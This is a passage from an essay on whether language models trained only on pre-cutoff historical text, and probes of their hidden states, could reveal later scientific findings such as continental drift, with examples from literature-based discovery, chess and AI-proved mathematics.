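*Quantum Abduction* (2025), which uses the dispute over continental drift as a case study in reasoning, lists the evidence Wegener could cite: matching fossils on both sides of oceans, traces of glaciers in places that are now tropical, and rock formations that continue from Africa into South America. Other geologists attributed these similarities to chance or to vanished land bridges, and Wegener couldn't explain what moved the continents.

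### Telling a current model to forget

Telling a current model to ignore everything after a chosen year would be much cheaper than training one only on older text. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which newer models have since replaced. The instructions worked about 82.5 per cent of the time when a question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who the US president is, but only 19.2 per cent of the time when a later event affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model told to use only knowledge from before 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet begun. Reasoning models did better on such questions, and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71 per cent. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026)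 proposes a more effective kind of prompt but warns that even this can't guarantee true forgetting.

A truth probe would probably still detect the modern view. Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play Darwin and other historical characters, and it answered every question about its identity in character. They also finetuned it on 300 answers in each character's voice. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the finetuning raised the probe's score for falsehoods the characters believed by only 0.05. When challenged, the finetuned model defended those falsehoods 14 per cent of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the falsehoods 62 per cent of the time. Training can therefore change a model's view somewhat, but most of its modern knowledge remains.

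Current models can also recognise a historical case from small clues. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which of the two was the reinterpretation. The model was right in 87 per cent of trials when the prompt included the names and in 48 per cent when neutral labels replaced them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even with neutral labels, it got relativity right every time, because the formula identifies the theory. The test covered only five episodes, two of them invented, but it suggests that a current model's success on old discoveries is mostly recall.

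### Filtering out the future

Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released the largest, talkie-1930, in April 2026. All of its training text is out of copyright in the United States (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that talkie's developers used older software to turn scanned pages into text, because modern vision-language models can insert present-day facts while transcribing. The developers also trained a second model on modern text, with the same architecture and amount of computation, according to their page for talkie-1930 (talkie-lm, *talkie-1930-13b*).

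In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, which they trained mainly on Harvard Library's scanned books. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits, and built the tokenizer from the old text. For the chat version, they composed every answer from words in a passage written before the cutoff.

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 and GPT-1905 are smaller, with 3.3 billion parameters each. GPT-1905 was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. Its model card, mhla's *GPT-1905*, describes it as familiar with Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory but not with special relativity or the photon.

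Some text from after the cutoff gets through the filters. Luo and colleagues note that talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936, though he was first elected two years after its cutoff. TypewriterLM dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that the library catalogue dates entirely to 1882, the year it began. An earlier version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably for the same reason. Such misdating is a particular risk for tests on old science. *Nature*, for example, began in 1869 and published one of the main papers on the spreading sea floor in 1963.

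To check the cutoffs, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and measured how poorly each model predicted their descriptions and dates, using the training loss in bits per byte of text. They also asked the chat versions about 1,744 of the events and counted the answers that gave correct details that were not in the question.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Surprise, before and after cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
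|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 1.14 → 1.61 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.24 → 1.60 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.46 → 2.04 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Surprise rises around each cutoff, while for Llama 3.1 8B it stays roughly level across the decades. The low figures in the last column can understate leakage, because a model that recalls few of the events before its cutoff will also recall few of the later events that leaked. If each model recalls leaked events as easily as earlier ones, dividing the last column by the one before it suggests that between 1.5 and 3 per cent of the later events had leaked. Some correct answers about later events may also have been lucky guesses.

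Surprise is an even weaker test for leaks. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on Classical Chinese books meant to date from before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu then redated the books and trained a new model, whose surprise relative to a modern model was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But the rise began before 1840, because the court chronicles that make up much of the later material end in 1820. In smaller models, adding later court records reduced the rise from 33 to 16 per cent. So surprise mainly measures how well the corpus covers a period. Liu still found at least four books apparently written after 1840 by searching the text for words that the cleaning rules had not used. None of the tests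 on the model had detected these books.

### Could such a model arrive at relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of scientific invention with a cutoff of 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity. As *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes it, researchers would exclude general relativity from the training text, supply the observations available beforehand and some consistency requirements, and see whether the system invents principles like Einstein's. Many of the theory's ingredients were in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

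TypewriterLM's cutoff is close to the one Hassabis proposed, but its corpus is poorly suited to the test. The text is in English, while Einstein wrote in German, and its only collection of scientific papers makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens.

In a similar project, *Machina Mirabilis*, Hla has tried to elicit relativity and quantum physics from GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900. A failure would be uninformative because the model's general abilities are weak. When Luo and colleagues gave its base version multiple-choice questions in school science, it got 23.9 per cent of the harder ones right, about what guessing would give.

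A success would also be hard to interpret. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900's chat version learned to follow instructions by training on answers that a modern language model had written freely, so a remark that sounds like Einstein could have come from those answers. The right equations from GPT-1905 would prove little, because Lorentz had published much of the mathematics of special relativity by 1904.

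The prompt can also give away part of the answer. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for an effect of the Earth's motion through the ether and found none. A prompt that describes their experiment and asks what is wrong with the ether gives the model both the experiment that matters and the assumption to drop. To measure how much such hints contribute, a researcher could write equally suggestive prompts about findings that turned out to be false, such as the N-rays that a French physicist announced in 1903. If the model rejects established physics just as readily in response to the N-ray prompts, the hints account for most of its answer about the ether. The researcher could repeat this check after any further training on physics.

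### Probing for superseded science

A model could derive a later theory through thousands of tokens of reasoning even if its hidden states did not initially favour that theory over the consensus of its day. Its hidden states could also favour continental drift while its answers repeated the textbooks, much as LLaMA-7B repeated myths that a probe could identify as false. Microscope AI depends mainly on the hidden states, and nobody appears to have published a study that probes those of a historical language model on scientific questions whose accepted answers have since changed.

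Such a study could start by fitting a truth probe to plain statements that people accepted or rejected both then and now. It would then apply the probe to four groups of statements, shown here for talkie:

| Group | Example | Experts in 1930 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded, with evidence against it in print | "Africa and South America have never been closer together than they are now" | true | false |
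| Superseded, with little or no evidence against it in print | "A human body cell normally contains 48 chromosomes" | true | false |
| Still accepted | "Whales are mammals" | true | true |
| Still rejected | "Intelligent beings dug canals on Mars" | false | false |

Biologists miscounted human chromosomes from the 1920s until 1956, when they found that there are 46. A careful reader in 1930 had little chance of working that out, but could have begun to doubt that the continents were fixed. To find out whether the model's hidden states reflect such doubts, the researcher would write each superseded claim in two versions and calculate

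margin = score of the version accepted today − score of the version accepted then

evidence effect = average margin (evidence in print) − average margin (little or no evidence)

If the probe only tracks expert opinion, both groups should have negative margins of about the same size, so the evidence effect should be near zero. A positive effect would suggest that the hidden states respond to published evidence, even if the margins stay negative. If margins have a standard deviation of 2 across topics, 50 topics in each group would give the effect a standard error of 0.4.

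The comparison matters because a low score for drift might reflect either the experts' rejection of it or the model's own estimate from the evidence. *On the Nature of Science* argues that drift was unreasonable within the geology of Wegener's time, so the evidence alone could have led the model to judge it false. The researcher would also have to match the two groups of claims for how confidently and how often experts stated them, or she could mistake the effect of a weaker consensus for an effect of evidence.

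The ether is a suitable test case for GPT-1900 and GPT-1905, but less so for talkie, because most physicists had given it up by 1930. *The Scientific Method* (2007) recounts that the Michelson–Morley result did not end the theory at once, and that neither Lorentz nor Poincaré abandoned it. However, Lorentz's final version predicts the same measurements as special relativity, so no experiment in the corpus could favour Einstein's theory over it. A probe that classified the ether as real would therefore not show that the model had ignored evidence. Continental drift is a better test, because moving continents leave different traces from fixed ones.

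A high score for drift in talkie could also come from Wegener's own arguments, since his book appeared in English in 1924. TypewriterLM's cutoff is earlier than the translation, but the American geologist Frank Taylor had already argued for moving continents in 1910. GPT-1900's cutoff is earlier than both. If drift scored well only in talkie, the likely explanation would be its advocates' arguments in the training text. A cleaner test would remove every passage that argues for drift, keep the descriptions of fossils and rocks, and train the model again. This is practical for small models, since Liu's main model has just under a billion parameters and took 21 hours to train on one processor.

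The still-rejected group guards against a related mistake. Suppose the researcher fits a second probe to half of the superseded topics, using today's verdicts as labels, and it does well on the other half. The probe might be using information about which experts were wrong, or it might just score any unpopular claim as true. In the second case, it would also score as true the astronomer Percival Lowell's claim that Mars had canals, which most of his colleagues rejected.

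The researcher should run the same statements through talkie's modern twin. If the twin's probe marks drift true and talkie's marks it false, while both do well on the control groups, the training text is the likely cause. *Chronologic*, by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark of 866 questions drawn from sources of 1831 to 1930. Talkie gave the right answer the highest probability on 44.0 per cent of the knowledge and inference questions, compared with 34.1 per cent for its twin. On filling gaps in period texts, the figures were 39.5 and 18.2 per cent. But old scanned pages differ from web pages in style and transcription errors as well as date, and Yakura and colleagues caution that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. They also warn that a historical model's answers don't establish what people of the period believed, so the researcher should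 take the verdicts of past experts from textbooks and historians.

Modern wording could also distort a historical model's scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of common sense in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. Statements for a historical model should therefore use the vocabulary of its period, for example "continental displacement" instead of "plate tectonics".

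Model size is harder to fix, because the finite supply of old text limits how far researchers can scale up. Talkie's base version answers 55.8 per cent of the easier school science questions correctly. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters, answers 50.8 per cent, and Qwen3-4B answers 77.4 per cent. A model at talkie's level may never connect a fossil in Brazil with one in Africa, so if its probe results matched the experts' views, we could conclude little about larger models.

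Even a clearly positive result would overstate how useful the probe would have been at the time, because modern researchers choose to test continental drift knowing that it happened. Geologists in 1925 would have had to test many unorthodox claims. Suppose they had tested 1,000, of which 10 were true, with a probe that marks 80 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones as true. It would have picked out 8 true claims and about 50 false ones, so only about one in seven of the claims it picked out would have been true.

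## Scientific results that no one had yet written down

Overturning an expert consensus is probably the hardest way for a model to add to science. A finding can lie beyond the training corpus in any of three ways:

- Several documents imply it together, but nobody has connected them.
- It becomes visible only when someone pools many noisy reports.
- It contradicts what nearly everyone writes, as continental drift did in 1925.

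A model could connect documents or pool reports even if it encoded only what experts believe. Suppose one group of specialists correctly writes that a substance thins the blood, and another correctly writes that thinner blood relieves some disease. Together, their beliefs suggest trying the substance on patients with the disease, although nobody yet believes it works. Whether hidden states encode the world or expert opinion therefore matters most for findings that contradict the corpus.

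### Connecting separate documents

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made such a connection by hand in 1986. He compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's phenomenon, in which the blood vessels of the fingers narrow sharply in the cold. Citations did not link the two groups, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help.

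A clinical trial later gave the idea some support. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a double-blind trial in which researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil. According to Swanson, the researchers concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold and delay the narrowing of the vessels. The trial was small and the conclusion cautious, but the hypothesis was new and came entirely from published text.

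Researchers now call this approach literature-based discovery. Its main difficulty is that there are far more possible connections than anyone could test. With 1,000 substances and 1,000 diseases, there are a million pairs. A substance that affects the blood may also do too little to relieve a disease, so researchers need a way to rank the candidates.

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, ranked materials by how likely they were to be thermoelectric, meaning able to turn a temperature difference into electricity. They trained Word2Vec on about 3.3 million abstracts, treating the formula of each compound as a word. Word2Vec learns two vectors for every word, one for predicting its neighbours and one for being predicted as a neighbour. The score for a compound was

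score = u(compound) · v("thermoelectric"),

where v is the first kind of vector and u the second, both scaled to length 1. A high score means that the compound is likely to appear near the word "thermoelectric", even if it never has.

In the corpus, 7,663 of the compounds never appeared alongside a thermoelectric term. Tshitoyan and colleagues compared their ranking of these compounds with quantum-mechanical calculations of each one's power factor, which partly determines how well a thermoelectric performs. The ten highest-ranked compounds had an average power factor of 40.8 units, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The connections behind a prediction were often easy to follow. CsAgGa₂Se₄, for example, tends to appear near "chalcogenide" and "band gap". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, and most have a band gap.

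They also trained separate vectors on 18 historical corpora, with cutoffs from 2001 to 2018, and followed the 50 top-ranked compounds from each. On average, a top-50 compound was eight times as likely to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years as a compound chosen at random from those not yet studied for this purpose. The vectors trained only on abstracts published before 2009 ranked CuGaTe₂ among the top five. Researchers reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it is now one of the best thermoelectrics known.

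The advantage falls from eightfold to threefold when the comparison is with random materials that have a band gap, so a simple rule from chemistry accounts for much of it. The eightfold figure also measures which compounds researchers went on to study, not which ones work. Since the score estimates what will appear near the word "thermoelectric", the vectors may partly have predicted the interests of materials scientists. The power factors are better evidence about the world, because they come from physics and were not used in training.

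Word vectors can only rank words by association. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a language model would draw a definite conclusion from information scattered across documents. The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and hidden ones with code names like "City 50337", which stood for Paris. No document named Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not infer its location from a nearby city. The researchers also added noise to the distances to stop the model matching them with memorised figures.

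Each of the ten finetuned models learned about five hidden cities, with 5,045 training examples for each. When asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time without writing out any reasoning. They also assigned a probability of 57 per cent to a typical food of the city's country when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The original model essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, so the finetuned models probably worked out the locations during training.

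This is direct evidence that predicting text can lead a model to combine facts from separate documents, as a model trained on the geological reports of 1925 would have to do. But the model had already learned where Paris was, so it only had to recognise which known city fitted the distances. Another task in *Connecting the Dots* is harder to explain as recognition. After training only on pairs of inputs and outputs, the model could state rules such as x + 883, though it did poorly on more complicated functions.

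The clues to a scientific finding are also much sparser than thousands of examples about the same few cities, and may lie in a handful of papers among billions of unrelated pages. Slocum and colleagues' results are a discouraging precedent, because their probe usually marked claims such as "Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air" as true, although the model had probably learned enough chemistry to doubt them.

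### Pooling noisy reports

Some findings are invisible in any single report. Suppose that each of n studies measures the same quantity. Each has an independent random error of typical size σ, and all share an error of size b, perhaps because they used the same faulty instrument. The typical error of their average is

error = √(σ² / n + b²).

With σ = 1 and b = 0.3, the error is 1.04 for one study, 0.32 for 100 studies pooled together, and still 0.30 for a million. Pooling removes only the independent part of the error, as a majority vote does with yes-or-no answers.

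*Connecting the Dots* included another task that required this kind of pooling. Some models learned to predict flips of a coin that landed heads 70 per cent of the time, and others learned to predict flips of one that landed heads 80 per cent of the time. Telling the two coins apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for the bias directly, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave "80 per cent" a higher probability than those trained on the other coin did. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

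Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tried something closer to real science. Their test, BrainBench, uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts in which the methods stayed the same but the result changed, for instance from a decrease to an increase. Human experts then had to pick the original. For the models, Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version,

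perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

where t is the number of tokens, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Perplexity is the average training loss per token in another form, so the test measures text likelihood.

The models averaged 81.4 per cent, and each beat the 171 human experts, who averaged 63.4 per cent. When the researchers counted just the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise, the experts' average rose only to 66.2 per cent. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and base models did better than their chat versions.

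The models might have seen the abstracts in training. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity with how well an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but easy for a model to predict has probably been memorised, and the Gettysburg Address showed this pattern. The BrainBench abstracts did not, but neither did scientific articles that some models were known to have trained on, so the check seems unable to detect a text that a model saw only once.

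Two other checks are more reassuring. Models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though preprints of the early ones had more time to enter the training data. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience articles, without any preprints or BrainBench abstracts, and it still beat the experts.

Luo and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends on "many noisy intertwined signals across subfields", which would make this a case of pooling. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they must have used the rest of the abstract. But scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so the opening sentences may hint at it. A stricter test would use plans that researchers registered before running their experiments.

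*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. Evidently, a model can succeed on the test without reading from methods to results as a person would. This fits the idea that the models rely on statistical associations between methods and findings, which exist in both directions.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict what neuroscientists report. If journals prefer striking results, or if a whole field uses the same flawed method, a model will assign lower perplexity to the reports that result. Luo and colleagues raise a related risk, that scientists might avoid studies whose expected result a model rates as unlikely, including some that could expose an error in the literature. However, the models were not simply copying expert judgement. The correlation between item difficulty for models and for people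 was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

### Playing better than the players

Chess has an accepted measure of skill, so it is possible to see exactly when pooling helps. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in records of online games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

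A model that reproduces the players' habits exactly can't outplay the best of them. Let R be the expected score of a way of playing. If k players contribute equally to the training data, then in Zhang and colleagues' simplified setting

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(player i) ≤ R(best player),

because an average can't exceed its largest term. The model improves on its players only if it stops making moves as often as they do and favours the most common one. One can achieve this by lowering the temperature τ, a setting that makes the probability of each move proportional to p^(1/τ). If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.66. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote.

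At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions, presumably ones where individual players tend to blunder. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the players' errors are. In positions that came up often, weaker players chose a wider range of moves, so their mistakes were more likely to cancel out. One can think of a 1000-rated player as a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes. Stronger players' remaining mistakes are apparently more alike. With only three training sets, the evidence is suggestive at best, but it is what the theory predicts. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it could find solutions beyond a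 human expert's reach.

A majority vote can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Suppose that ten experts each know one of ten subjects and guess on the rest, and that every question has four possible answers. Each expert is right 32.5 per cent of the time. On any question, the expert who knows the subject gives the correct answer and a quarter of the other nine guess it, so it gets 32.5 per cent of the votes, while each wrong answer gets 22.5 per cent. The most common answer is therefore correct on every subject. But if the other nine all repeat the same wrong answer, which is roughly the situation Wegener faced, that answer gets 90 per cent of the votes.

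Abreu, Zhang and colleagues continued this work in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using simulated experts who write text about a network of facts. They distinguish three ways for a model to surpass its sources: removing their random errors, selecting the right source for each question, and generalising to things that no source knew. Several kinds of diversity in the training data helped models surpass their sources. This is more encouraging for fields with many independent lines of research than for fields where everyone learned from the same textbook.

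### Contradicting what nearly everyone writes

The clearest recent case of a model contradicting expert opinion comes from mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that the best arrangement has at most

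n^(1 + o(1))

pairs, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. As OpenAI recounts, for decades mathematicians widely believed that nothing could do much better than the grid. In May 2026, one of the company's models disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements with at least

n^(1 + δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The number of pairs per point then grows as a fixed power of n, while under the conjecture it would grow more slowly than any such power.

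According to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then wrote a shorter version of the proof and verified it. They trace its crucial ideas to several earlier groups of mathematicians. The model therefore seems to have reached a conclusion that contradicted its training text by connecting work already in that text.

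In August 2026, OpenAI published ten more results of this kind from its Astra model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about operator algebras. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that all ten came with proofs that a computer can check. Scientific American found that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019.

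These cases are easier than continental drift in some respects. Mathematicians openly describe conjectures as unproved, so the question appears in the corpus as unsettled, whereas geologists in 1925 mostly stated as fact that continents don't move. The researchers also told the model which claim to examine, which someone looking for unknown errors in a field could not do.

The disproof also does not show that the hidden states represented the conjecture as false before the model began to reason. A researcher with access to the model could test this by applying a truth probe to the statement of the conjecture alone. If the probe scored it as true, the insight would have come from the reasoning, and reading the hidden states beforehand would have revealed only what mathematicians already believed.

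### Learning from results

Models that solve research problems have usually learned from more than human writing. Developers first train them to predict text and then train them further on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, developers trained DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics and programming problems.

This second stage rewards something different. Suppose that 70 per cent of writers make the same mistake in a calculation and the rest get it right. Text prediction favours a probability of 0.7 for the wrong answer. If a checker instead gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, then

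expected reward = p(right answer),

which is highest when the model always gives the right answer, however many writers are wrong. Krestnikov's models had no preference between true arithmetic and an equally common false rule, and a calculator used as a checker would have broken the tie. The method works only if the model sometimes tries the right answer, since otherwise it never receives a reward to learn from.

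The checker must also be independent of the writers. A calculator is, but a model trained on an answer key from a 1925 geology textbook would have learned the geologists' mistake. It is unclear how far training on checkable problems improves a model's judgement on questions that no program can check.

AlphaZero, a chess system from Google DeepMind, learned without human games by playing against itself, with the rules of chess determining who won. Its training included no opinions about good play, so it could discover ideas that contradict those of strong players. Zhang and colleagues' models could mainly remove the scattered mistakes of the players they learned from. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate them. All four became better at solving such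 positions.

This experiment is the nearest thing yet to the microscope that Olah described, since people studied a trained network and learned something they could use themselves. Four players are a small sample, and chess is a convenient subject because the result of a game doesn't depend on what anyone believes. But the experiment suggests that people can extract new knowledge from a network that has it. It is uncertain whether a text-trained model has acquired such knowledge in the first place.

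Measurements can play a similar part in the sciences. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from structures determined experimentally, largely by X-ray crystallography, and researchers tested it on proteins whose structures nobody had yet published. Its errors can reflect the limits of those measurements, or which kinds of protein people chose to study, but not a popular theory of how proteins fold. A text-trained model gets such measurements only when someone writes them down, as with the economic statistics that Buckmann and colleagues read from hidden states.

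### Mathematics that proof can settle

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they belong to 372 groups of related results and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites *Scientific American*.

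A correct proof establishes a result regardless of whether the model encodes the world or the opinions of mathematicians. The proof holds even if the model arrived at it through a false belief about which approach would work. A reader can check each step without knowing where the idea came from, and a computer can do the checking if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

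Many of the manuscripts don't yet have this assurance, since Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that nobody has independently verified the claims. Until someone checks the informal proofs, readers must judge them mainly by the model's record, and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

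Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. People still have to judge whether these express the problem mathematicians had in mind, and whether the result is new. Even so, any empirical claim would raise many more doubts. No program could have checked Wegener's theory for the geologists of 1925, because much of the evidence that eventually persuaded their successors came from magnetic surveys of the sea floor that nobody had yet carried out.
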